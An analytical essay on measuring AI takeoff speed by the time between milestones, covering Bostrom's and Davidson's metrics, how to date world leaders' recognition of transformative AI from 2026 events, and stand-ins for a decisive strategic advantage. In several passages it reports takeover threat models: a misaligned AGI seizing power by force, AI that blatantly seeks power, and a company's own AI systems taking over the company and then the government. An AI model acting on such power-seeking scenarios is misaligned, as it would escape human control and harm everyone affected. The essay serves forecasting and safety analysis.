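# Measuring AI takeoff speed by the time between milestones

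## What takeoff speed means and how an interval measures it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from significantly capable or influential to far beyond human ability, or to transformative in its effects on the world. Takeoff speed is how quickly that happens, and one way to measure it is by the calendar time between two milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts milestones of this kind, and the group estimates a year and a half between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how AI companies might pace their work, repeats this estimate for development at full speed, meaning that a company allocates its computing power as usual and no regulation applies.

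The first of these milestones is Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. Superintelligence comes after TED-AI and is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. An interval that continues to superintelligence will be longer than one that stops at TED-AI.

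In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when some level of AI will arrive, which is separate from takeoff speed. Two forecasters can both expect human-level AI in 2040 but disagree about whether economically important AI will by then have existed for ten years or ten months. When the AI Futures Project revised its model in December 2025, its forecast for full coding automation (the Automated Coder milestone) became about three to five years later, but that change alone does not determine how long the period after the milestone will last.

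The speed of takeoff and the arrival date of human-level AI are related. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, explains how. If the amount of computation needed to train human-level AI stays fixed, a faster takeoff implies a later arrival, because the weaker systems that come first do less to speed up research. If human-level AI needs less computation than people thought, it arrives sooner and takeoff also tends to be faster.

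### Where the clock starts

The best-known scheme, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, classifies takeoffs by the time from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, explains his reasoning. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Effort should rise once machines reach human level, because success attracts money. It should rise again after crossover, Bostrom's term for the point beyond which most of the improvement comes from the system itself. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not exclude a slow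 one.

The notes dispute the step that puts crossover close to human level, because a tool can contribute to its own development while still being far from driving it. In their example, Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its staff spend half a percent of their working hours searching. The improvement would save 0.05 percent of their time, which would do very little to speed up the next improvement.

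Davidson measures an earlier period. In Open Philanthropy's summary of his work, he explains that he thinks the bigger dispute is over how long AI will take to go from being below human level but hugely consequential to reaching human level. His main interval therefore starts when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. The end of the interval requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Davidson means an AI system or collection of systems that can readily do virtually all the cognitive tasks humans do. He uses "cognitive" broadly, to include the part of a plumber's job that involves looking at a leak and deciding what to do about it.

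Davidson's simulations gave a median of about three years for this interval. One run in ten gave less than ten months, and one in ten gave more than a decade. Davidson's best guess for Bostrom's interval, from AGI to superintelligence, was less than a year. The length of takeoff in the same forecast therefore depends on which interval defines it.

People mix up the two intervals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, which is Bostrom's interval, and shortly afterwards as the time from AI that marginally speeds up research to AI that can fully replace human researchers. Neither description matches the interval for which Davidson reported three years.

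### Capability and impact

The term "takeoff" also leaves unclear what is growing. Davidson separates capability takeoff, how fast the abilities of AI systems grow, from impact takeoff, how fast their effects on the world grow. He suggests measuring impact takeoff from when AI adds around $5 trillion a year to world output to when transformative AI arrives. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, for example by making economic growth about ten times faster.

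A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. If AI systems become extremely capable within a year, but regulation, safety concerns and the work of installing them hold back their use for decades, capability takes off fast and impact slowly. Impact can take off faster than capability if more advanced systems meet shorter delays in adoption, because their effects then arrive closer together than the advances behind them. In Davidson's extreme version, regulation keeps AI almost entirely out of the economy, so economic statistics show almost no effect before a misaligned AGI, one pursuing goals that its makers did not intend, takes power from humanity by force.

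The two can diverge even without regulation, simply because of arithmetic. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical economy with two parts, one driven by AI and one by everything else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the AI part begins at a thousandth of the size of the rest and doubles every year, while the rest stands still. The AI part adds less than 1 percent to total output in its fourth year and about 20 percent in its ninth. Although it grows at the same rate throughout, anyone watching only total output would report a sudden takeoff.

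Davidson thought impact takeoff was probably more important than capability takeoff and harder to forecast, since a forecast of impact needs a forecast of capability plus assumptions about equipment, regulation and the labour needed to integrate AI. Those assumptions can also differ between domains. For example, a shortage of physical equipment might hold back technological progress in general but do little to stop AI from giving its controller a large military advantage. Capability measures avoid some of these problems, but Davidson admits that they are hard to observe and that some may be artefacts of a growth model that don't clearly correspond to anything real.

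### Why "fast" and "slow" mislead

AI Impacts, a research group, describes taking off as going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for whether takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Existing definitions also concern different aspects of takeoff. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "foom" concerns where it happens, in a single project that leaves the rest of the world behind. The economist Robin Hanson rejected that picture, so he is often considered a believer in slow takeoff, although he argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months. Tobias Baumann, who writes on risks from advanced AI, proposed tracking how fast autonomous systems' share of world economic activity rises, and allowed that the relevant "time" might be economic or political change rather than clock time. Others ask only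 whether progress stays on its earlier trend or jumps off it.

Because "takeoff speed" has so many meanings, people can appear to disagree about speed when they actually agree. Suppose two people both expect superintelligence two years after human-level AI. One calls this "fast" because she thinks a single company will pull away, and the other calls it "slow" because he thinks many companies will advance together. Their disagreement is about who will hold the technology.

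Two people may also agree that takeoff will be "slow" but mean different things by it. Bostrom uses the word for a takeoff that lasts decades or longer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses a test that compares successive doublings of world output. A takeoff is slow by his test if output doubles over four years and then doubles again in one, so it can be over in five years.

The words "slow" and "fast" also give the wrong picture of the years before the end of takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay, superimposes a gradual curve of AI progress on one that stays low and then leaps. The gradual curve is higher at every point, so AI is more capable sooner in the "slow" world. A forum post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* makes the same complaint. One commenter there leaned toward speaking of long and short duration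 between named levels of ability, for instance from AI that triples the labour going into research to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete.

Better definitions will not settle every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Stating an interval shows which disagreements remain once the terms are clear.

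### Serial-time metrics

Davidson calls this kind of measure a serial-time metric, where "serial" refers to elapsed calendar time. The metric does not count person-hours, so two years of preparation are the same length whether a hundred people or a hundred thousand are preparing. Unlike Christiano's test, it does not compare one growth rate with another.

Besides the intervals his model can forecast, Davidson listed three others that he thought plausibly useful. The first starts when AI has convinced more than 30 percent of world leaders that it will be transformative, and ends when an AI would give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. This interval is the time governments would have between realising how much AI matters and facing someone able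 to override them all.

The second interval runs from "misaligned AI that blatantly seeks power" to AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if it were misaligned. The end milestone is a level of ability, so a well-behaved system can reach it too. The interval measures how long an unmistakable warning would precede the danger.

Davidson's third measure of takeoff speed is the time AI takes to go from a weaker strategically significant capability to a stronger one. The measure leaves both capabilities open, so a military planner might choose two levels of skill at cyberattack.

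He cautioned that his framework offers no straightforward way to forecast the three milestones. Someone must first translate each one into a quantity that the model calculates, such as the rate of economic growth, the share of 2020's cognitive tasks that AI has automated, the number of AGIs that the world's computers could run, or the factor by which AI multiplies human intellectual output. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the model can predict when AI could readily automate 30 percent of research and development, but not when AI becomes superhuman at persuasion, or lethal if misaligned. Davidson thinks such abilities plausibly rise along with things the model does predict.

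Some of the three intervals would be easier to translate than others. Later in the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that even the simplest version of his method could handle the power-seeking interval, provided that each of its milestones corresponds to some amount of training computation. That assumption is reasonable for a level of ability, but much less so for a change of mind among heads of government, which depends on demonstrations, advisers and headlines as well as on what the systems can do.

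Davidson finds serial-time metrics easier to understand than growth ratios, but calls their endpoints "pretty arbitrary". His full report times the economy's passage from 5 percent annual growth to 20 percent, while the summary uses 5 and 30 for the same idea. He started his main interval at 20 percent of tasks because a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars could account for 5 percent, and because at 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. Those are sensible reasons to choose a number between 5 and 50, but they don't single out 20. Even with the percentages fixed, the median depends on which tasks are counted. It is 2.9 years for tasks from the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks from software and hardware research alone.

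### The four parts of a usable metric

Arbitrary endpoints do less harm when they are stated, because readers can then object to them or substitute others. A usable metric needs a start milestone, an end milestone, a rule for dating both, and a condition under which the interval is supposed to hold.

People most often leave out the condition under which an interval holds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, uses the AI Futures Project's interval of 18 months for a company that puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. In the paper's model, a company that slows down spends more months at each level of ability, so the 18-month figure applies only if no government steps in.

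The dating rule must specify whether a milestone is reached when an AI could do something or when it has been done. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is used in widely available products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. The gaps between these dates vary widely. Factories in the United States began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Davidson's "readily" is a dating rule for capability: AI can readily do a task once it would be profitable for organisations to make the necessary adjustments and they could finish them within a year if they made it a priority, whether or not any organisation does so.

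An interval can be misleading when its start and end are dated by different rules. Suppose a modest capability exists from 2030 and a much stronger one from 2033, and each takes four years to show its effects, which therefore appear in 2034 and 2037. The interval is three years whether it is measured between the two capabilities or between their effects. But it is seven years from the first capability to the second effect, and minus one year from the first effect to the second capability.

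Davidson's first metric can take this last form. It runs from a realisation among world leaders, which is an event in the world, to AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage, which may exist in a data centre before anyone has used it. If leaders are slow to notice, the interval shrinks even though the technology develops no faster. A negative value would mean that the decisive system existed before a third of the leaders had understood what was coming.

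## Dating leaders' recognition that AI will be transformative

Davidson's first metric starts with AI that causes more than 30 percent of world leaders to realise that AI will be transformative. He did not say how to tell when that has happened. Anyone dating this milestone has to decide which leaders to count, what a leader must do to show the realisation, and whether to measure from the AI system or from the leaders' change of mind.

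### Which leaders count

The simplest method counts every country equally. The United Nations has 193 members, so "more than 30 percent" means at least 58 heads of government. Most leaders govern countries that build no advanced AI, and some have little reason to form a view of it. The fifty-eighth leader could therefore recognize that AI will be transformative years after the leaders who can affect how it develops.

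Whether the 30 percent threshold is met depends on how leaders are weighted. If they are weighted by GDP, the American and Chinese leaders together pass it but neither does alone, because the United States produces roughly a quarter of world output and China roughly a sixth. If they are weighted by military spending or computing power, the American president probably passes it alone. If only the United States and China count, the 30 percent figure no longer matters, because one leader out of two is already half.

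Which leaders to count depends on the purpose of the interval. Dating when a broad treaty becomes possible requires the 58 leaders, but one or two are enough to date when a government with authority over the leading AI companies understood what those companies were building. In either case the count can fall, since leaders lose office and their successors may not share their views, so the milestone should be the first date on which the share passes 30 percent.

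### What it takes to realise something

Davidson uses "transformative" to mean on a par with the industrial revolution, which is a much stronger claim than that AI is important. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he granted that governments, chip manufacturers and investors already knew AI was strategically important, but argued that their actions implied that they greatly underestimated its potential. Leaders' actions are also a sensible test of whether they "realise" that AI will be transformative.

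A leader's private belief is closest to what "realise" means, but outsiders can't date it. Speeches can be dated, but they commit a leader to little. Spending and binding laws are better evidence because they commit a leader to more, though they come later and also depend on other things, such as a legislature's consent. "Realise" also implies that the belief is true. If AI turns out not to be transformative, no leader will have realised that it is, so any date a forecaster gives today is provisional.

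Believing that AI will be transformative is different from believing that it is dangerous. When Davidson explains why takeoff speed matters, he asks separately how early the world will get clear evidence of AI risk and of AI's transformative potential. His metric uses only the evidence of transformative potential. A president who expects AI to remake the economy has met the start milestone, even if they are not worried about it.

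Davidson's wording refers to the AI that causes the belief, but one could also date the milestone by the belief itself. If a company finishes a system in January 2030 and releases it in June, and enough leaders are convinced by March 2031, the start milestone could fall on any of those three dates. The system's date suits a model that calculates capabilities, but the date of the belief is more useful for measuring how much warning governments had. The system's date is also hard to establish, because leaders seldom change their minds over a single system.

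Recognition can then be defined as the first date by which more than 30 percent of a named group of leaders, with stated weights, have personally and publicly said that AI's effects will be on the scale of the industrial revolution, and have backed that statement with a formal act of government. The forecaster should separately record the date of the AI systems that persuaded them.

### Ways of measuring recognition

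The most direct way to date this recognition is to ask officials. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and found deep uncertainty. One interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thought the military effect of AI would depend less on the technology than on whether armed forces could absorb it.

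These remarks suggest that by early 2026 many American officials had heard the case for transformative AI without acting as though they believed it. The remarks do not give a percentage, and neither Danzig nor Shanahan was still in office. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how governments see its technology. A survey could do better if it asked serving officials anonymously, every year, whether they expected AI to matter about as much as the smartphone, the internet or the industrial revolution. If it only asked whether AI will be "transformative", people who mean very different things by the word would all agree. Heads of government would probably leave the form to their staff, so even a good survey would measure the staff's views instead of the leader's.

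Polls of the general public cannot show when leaders recognized that AI will be transformative. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79 percent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models. A forecaster can learn from that result about the pressure on leaders, but little about what leaders think.

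Speeches and parliamentary records cover many more countries and go back years, but they also include people who are not leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, for example, but that does not show what the president believes. Counting keywords is a bigger problem. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as far as the law allows. A program that counts mentions of superintelligence in American government documents would therefore register a surge in recognition that autumn even if no official had changed his mind. The order also refers to AI's "transformative capabilities", so a search for Davidson's term "transformative" would match it too.

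Trump's reasons for the change had little to do with forecasting. He had complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025 and told the United Nations in September 2026 that his replacement term sounded better. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered people who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY". The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the dispute as mainly political, an attempt to put a positive spin on AI while the public worries about security and data centres. The federal broadcaster VOA has since used "SI" in its reporting, so the problem extends to news archives.

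Translation also makes recognition harder to date. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements of their new talks side by side. In otherwise very similar sentences, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on the new name, but Beijing's text does not use it. A human coder would treat the announcements as one agreement, but a keyword count would score them differently.

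Budgets and government programmes are harder to produce for show. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), directs the Department of Energy to combine national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data into one system for AI-driven research. The same year he signed an order to promote exports of American AI. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), describes AI as a foundational technology that will define economic growth and national security for decades. Both measures are as consistent with ordinary industrial policy, like government support for aircraft or semiconductors, as with a leader's belief that another industrial revolution is coming. Budgets also miss secret military spending and understate the conviction of a government that is happy to let companies pay.

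Laws and treaties show leaders' commitment but omit some of the most relevant acts. After Trump and Xi met in China in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, so a search of treaties would not find it. Governments can also use procedures before making them public. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates were still urging Trump on 9 September to publish the framework his government had been using to review advanced AI systems since a June order.

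### Coding the record of 2026

The definition can be tested on the events of September 2026. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle "something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". The next day the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, briefed the Security Council along with a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, told the council that the dangers were real and imminent, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

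The briefing shows what the Council heard, but not what its members' leaders believed. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Britain and France spoke through their foreign ministers, the United States through a White House adviser and China through its ambassador. They mostly discussed regulation. France wanted an international framework and China wanted stronger rules and emergency mechanisms, while the American adviser opposed a global regulator. Their positions on regulation do not show how much change they expect from AI. Even if we counted the leaders of all 15 Council members as convinced that AI will be transformative, they would represent less than 8 percent of the UN's member states.

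Another generous rule, counting a government's support for an international scientific panel on AI as recognition, would produce a much earlier date. The UN General Assembly, where every member has a seat, created such a panel in 2025, so the count could have reached 58 that year. But a government may support a scientific panel because it is still undecided about whether AI will be transformative.

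On 24 September Xi met Trump at the White House and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. On the 25th Washington announced the new dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. On the 29th Trump and executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls within each company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The federal government had not yet defined "super intelligence", and Trump's renaming order of the 29th called for a proposed definition within 60 days.

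Three rules, from loose to strict, give different dates for the two most powerful leaders.

| Rule | What the leader must do | Trump | Xi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Publicly call AI one of the great technological changes in history | July 2025 | No such statement in these events |
| Middle | Personally compare AI's effects to the industrial revolution, and adopt a formal measure on advanced AI, even a voluntary one | 22 September 2026 | Measure adopted, but no such comparison in these events |
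| Strict | Commit public money or binding law on a scale that makes sense only if AI will be transformative | Not met by November 2026 | Not met in these events |

Trump's speech at an AI summit in Washington meets the loose rule. He called AI "one of the most important technological revolutions in the history of the world", according to The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI*. An earlier speech might also qualify, which is a weakness of such a loose rule.

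Trump's date under the middle rule is firmer. The formal measure is an order of 2 June 2026, which lets the government vet the most advanced AI systems for security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. A coder who finds an earlier comparison with the industrial revolution could move the date back only as far as June, unless an earlier measure also qualifies. A coder who thinks the June order is too weak to count would use the dialogue or the accord instead, which would move the date to 25 or 29 September. Trump does look half-hearted about the order, since Newsday (2026) reported that he had postponed signing a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead.

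The start is 14 months later under the middle rule than under the loose one. If AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage arrived in September 2028 (a hypothetical date), the interval would be 38 months under the loose rule, 24 under the middle one, and less than 22, possibly negative, under the strict one. None of these dates applies to the original 58 leaders, because the events of September show the personal views of only a few.

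Trump's record also contains evidence against the middle date. He told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and at a summit in Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." One could conclude that Trump does not mean what he says about the industrial revolution, since someone who expected an upheaval that large would want more than voluntary promises.

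That inference is too quick. At the United Nations, Trump gave the size of the change as his reason for not slowing AI down, and someone who expects AI to decide which country leads the world might well reason that way. But he also has a political motive to make AI sound magnificent, and his wording has varied. On 29 September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Far bigger than internet’: Trump doubles down on renaming AI ‘superintelligence’*, he attributed the comparison to others ("they're saying"). His speeches can't show whether he believes the claim or is just promoting AI. Action that required a major sacrifice could, and a vast public programme to build AI faster would be as good a sign of belief as a binding limit. Either would satisfy the strict rule, but neither the accord nor the Genesis Mission comes close. The middle date is best read as when Trump had both made the claim and acted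 on AI. He may have come to believe the claim earlier or later.

### The investors' wake-up

Davidson's model includes a "wake-up", after which spending on AI rises much faster. He lists the actors who wake up as the governments of powerful nations, militaries and the leaders of large technology companies, but the model includes only their spending and has no variable for what politicians believe. The wake-up happens when AI has automated about 6 percent of cognitive labour. Davidson reasoned that these actors would wake up at the latest when AI was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year, and probably much earlier, when impressive demonstrations made it obvious that AI could do so.

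He guesses that after the wake-up, spending on the largest training run grows at a continuously compounded rate of 97 percent a year, which multiplies it by about 2.6 annually. This rate is the sum of 22 percent growth in the world's supply of AI chips and 75 percent growth in the share of that supply used for the largest run. The share can rise only ten- to a thousandfold before it reaches its limit, which takes roughly three to nine years at 75 percent. After that, spending on the largest run can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

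Davidson chose 22 percent because he thought factories, not willingness to pay, would limit the supply of chips. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at rates of 20 to 45 percent, but chips have a more complicated supply chain, and a new chip factory takes two to five years to build. He called his estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The report put the wake-up at around 2034. Within months of its publication, Astral Codex Ten judged that date far too late, but doubted that the wake-up had already happened, since spending was nowhere near a wartime footing. The essay also points out that the model uses a single date for convenience, and that a real wake-up would be gradual. Political recognition is gradual too, which is one reason the date depends so much on the rule used to set it.

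Spending also lacks a clear benchmark. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* discusses GATE, a model in which the best level of AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion. Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, was a commitment of $500 billion, a fiftieth of that. The gap could mean that investors had not yet fully recognised AI's potential, but it could just as well mean that the model overstates what AI investment would return. Epoch AI itself finds such an aggressive figure puzzling. Davidson's test is easier to apply, because it depends only on whether spending has started to grow faster.

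When investors recognise that AI will be transformative, they fund larger training runs, which bring the end milestone closer. When political leaders recognise it, they may slow development with regulation or speed it up with public money, though Trump's promise to keep America ahead of China suggests the latter. If investors recognise it first, AI will already be advancing faster by the time leaders do, so the interval will be shorter than leaders would have expected from the earlier pace of progress.

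## Dating a decisive strategic advantage

Davidson's first metric ends when AI gives its controller a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for the ability to dominate the world. A government with that ability might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or it might try and fail through bad luck, so neither peace nor a failed attempt proves that nobody had the advantage. For example, only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It never tried to conquer the world with them, so people can still argue about whether it could have.

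The advantage also depends on what rivals have. An AI system that would be decisive against rivals with nothing like it may give little advantage if they finish their own a month later. An actor can therefore gain or lose the advantage while its own technology stays the same, so the end milestone, like recognition, should be the first date anyone holds it.

Outsiders may not find out when an actor has gained a decisive strategic advantage. A government that discovered how to disable another country's missiles would keep the discovery secret, because the other country would otherwise fix the weakness. The government itself may be unsure that its method works, because it can't fully test the method without using it.

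### Observable stand-ins

The closest military proxy for a decisive strategic advantage is the ability to disarm every nuclear-armed rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would let the state subdue adversaries, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, but they would keep their nuclear deterrent. A "strategic monopoly" would also upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the state's will. Only the monopoly fits Bostrom's definition, so a forecaster who uses subnuclear dominance as the milestone will probably date the advantage too early. The disarming test can also give a date that is too late, because an actor that gained control of a nuclear power from within, by persuasion or a coup, would never need to disarm it.

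Economic leads are easier to observe. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, describes a situation in which an early lead in AI feeds on itself. Gaps in productivity and income keep widening, and short of a large outside shock, no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. He models two blocs, a leader and a follower. In the simplest version, investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful. Once any head start has faded, the gap in the quality of their AI (*x*) and the gap in how widely they use it (*z*) change as follows:

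d*x*/d*t* = λₓ*x* + β*z*

d*z*/d*t* = ρ*x* + λ_z*z*

The two λ terms are negative when imitation and saturation would close each gap if the other had no effect on it. β is how much a bloc's AI improves through use, and ρ is how strongly improvements in that AI widen its use. Even with both λ terms negative, the gaps widen if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. For example, if each gap alone would shrink at a rate of 20 percent a year, the product of the two λ terms is 0.04, and the lead grows without limit once β and ρ both exceed 0.2.

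A forecaster could use the date on which the feedback crosses that threshold, but hardly anyone would notice it. In Sytsma's simulations, many runs were diverging but had not reached a 100-fold income gap after 20 years. In those runs, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher. A 100-fold gap would be obvious, but it took about ten years on average to appear in runs with an intelligence explosion, where better AI speeds up the next improvement, and longer in the others.

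About a fifth of the runs converged, meaning that the follower caught up. This share is not an estimate of the real chance of convergence, because it depends on the values Sytsma chose for λₓ. He drew them evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and a positive value produces an intelligence explosion, so about five runs in eight had one built in. He presents the results as the behaviour of a model under very wide uncertainty, and says that an economic advantage of this kind does not imply the power to compel others by force.

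Another economic test is whether one actor outgrows the rest of the world. Sytsma cites 2025 work by Davidson, which emphasises that faster growth could bring dominance through sheer economic size. A commenter on the forum post *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests that an AI with resources equal to more than half of world output could probably take over by brute military force. The commenter means this threshold as an upper limit, because persuasion or an unforeseen weakness might let an actor with far fewer resources succeed.

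How long a country takes to reach half of world output depends heavily on how much faster it grows than the rest of the world. A country that starts with a quarter of world output has a third as much as everyone else combined, so that ratio must triple for it to reach half. If the ratio rises by 10 percent a year, this takes between 11 and 12 years. At 26 percent a year, roughly the pace that produces a 100-fold gap in 20 years, it takes a little under five. But the *Takeoff speeds report* warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. Having half of world output also doesn't protect a country from a nuclear strike, so the threshold is less of an upper limit than it seems.

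Control of computing power might give an earlier signal. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI chips the currency of economic power, because AI that can do skilled work turns capital into labour. A state's power would then depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a response to their paper, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the amount of AI a country can run would become one of the main factors in its economic power, even if nobody achieved full strategic dominance.

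One could date the end milestone to when a single actor controls more than half of the world's most advanced AI chips, since outsiders can estimate the number of chips from sales and electricity use. If AI has become a large part of the economy by then, owning that many chips would take a large part of the world's spending, so the test suits states and alliances more than companies. The test also doesn't settle who controls a chip that an American company owns and operates abroad, and a rival with better algorithms may do more with fewer chips.

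These stand-ins could easily occur in different years. Disarmament comes closest to what Bostrom meant, but the public would probably learn of it last. A forecaster who uses an economic test should call the result the time to an economic lead or to a majority of chips.

### A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

Davidson expected a faster takeoff to make a decisive advantage more likely, because AI progress would have less time to spread. Kokotajlo (*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, 2019) argued that a gradual takeoff could produce one too. He started from Christiano's prediction that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", and gave at least a 30 percent chance that such a future would include a single AI project, or a single AI, able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

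Kokotajlo's argument starts with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and aircraft 30 years newer than their opponents' would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. He borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means about a 90 percent chance of winning, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. If so, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world.

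He then assumed that when progress speeds up, the lead that an actor needs becomes shorter in proportion. The arithmetic is simple multiplication and division:

| Speed of progress, compared with the historical rate | What a six-month lead is worth at the historical rate | Lead needed to be 30 years ahead at the historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 months | 30 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 3 years |
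| 60 times | 30 years | 6 months |
| 100 times | 50 years | Just under 4 months |

Kokotajlo thought that leads of four months to three years were fairly common in technology. In his scenario, the leading company starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, which requires progress at 30 to 300 times the historical rate. The table gives only 5 to 50 years for the speeds in Christiano's prediction. At ten times the historical rate, six months falls far short of the 30 years that Kokotajlo's historical examples call for.

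Critics objected that one project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to overtake everyone. Kokotajlo answered that the project only has to keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. It then has access to more ideas than any rival, even though most new ideas come from elsewhere.

### The flaw in the argument

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a mistake he explains in his review of the post. Suppose that the leader has 100 ideas that the second project lacks, and that each project finds 100 a year. The leader is then a year ahead. If both projects speed up to 1,000 ideas a year, the second needs only about five weeks to find the missing 100. Each project now makes as much progress in those five weeks as it used to make in a year, so the speed-up hasn't increased the leader's advantage.

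To stay a year ahead, the leader would now need 1,000 secret ideas. It can keep that lead if every project makes all its progress by itself. Kokotajlo compares such projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. If the leader takes 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader still gains a little distance, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

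The table therefore applies only to a lead that still exists after progress has sped up. To keep such a lead, the project must make much of the relevant progress itself, its rivals must be slow to steal its results or find them independently, and it must have enough money to keep its best technology off the market. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought all this was realistic. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb, and Google's parent company was covering losses of around a billion dollars a year at DeepMind, its AI company. But investors may be less patient once AI is making the economy grow quickly, because a project that sells nothing would soon be poor compared with competitors that sell and reinvest.

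Kokotajlo still believed that a gradual takeoff can lead to a decisive advantage. In the review he suggested that one corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. But he admitted that his central argument now supports nearly the opposite conclusion, since the more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to stay ahead. He tentatively thought a decisive advantage was still more likely in an AI takeoff than in past accelerations, because spying and leaks would probably not speed up as much as the technology.

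He also reported that Christiano found such an advantage plausible for major nations, but not for smaller entities such as corporations. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a company that takes over the American government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, probably after the company's own AI systems have taken over the company.

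By then Kokotajlo had become more interested in the point of no return, the moment after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. This point could come before anyone has the power to dominate the world, so an interval that ends with a decisive strategic advantage may overstate the time available to prevent a bad outcome.

### Obstacles to a quick advantage

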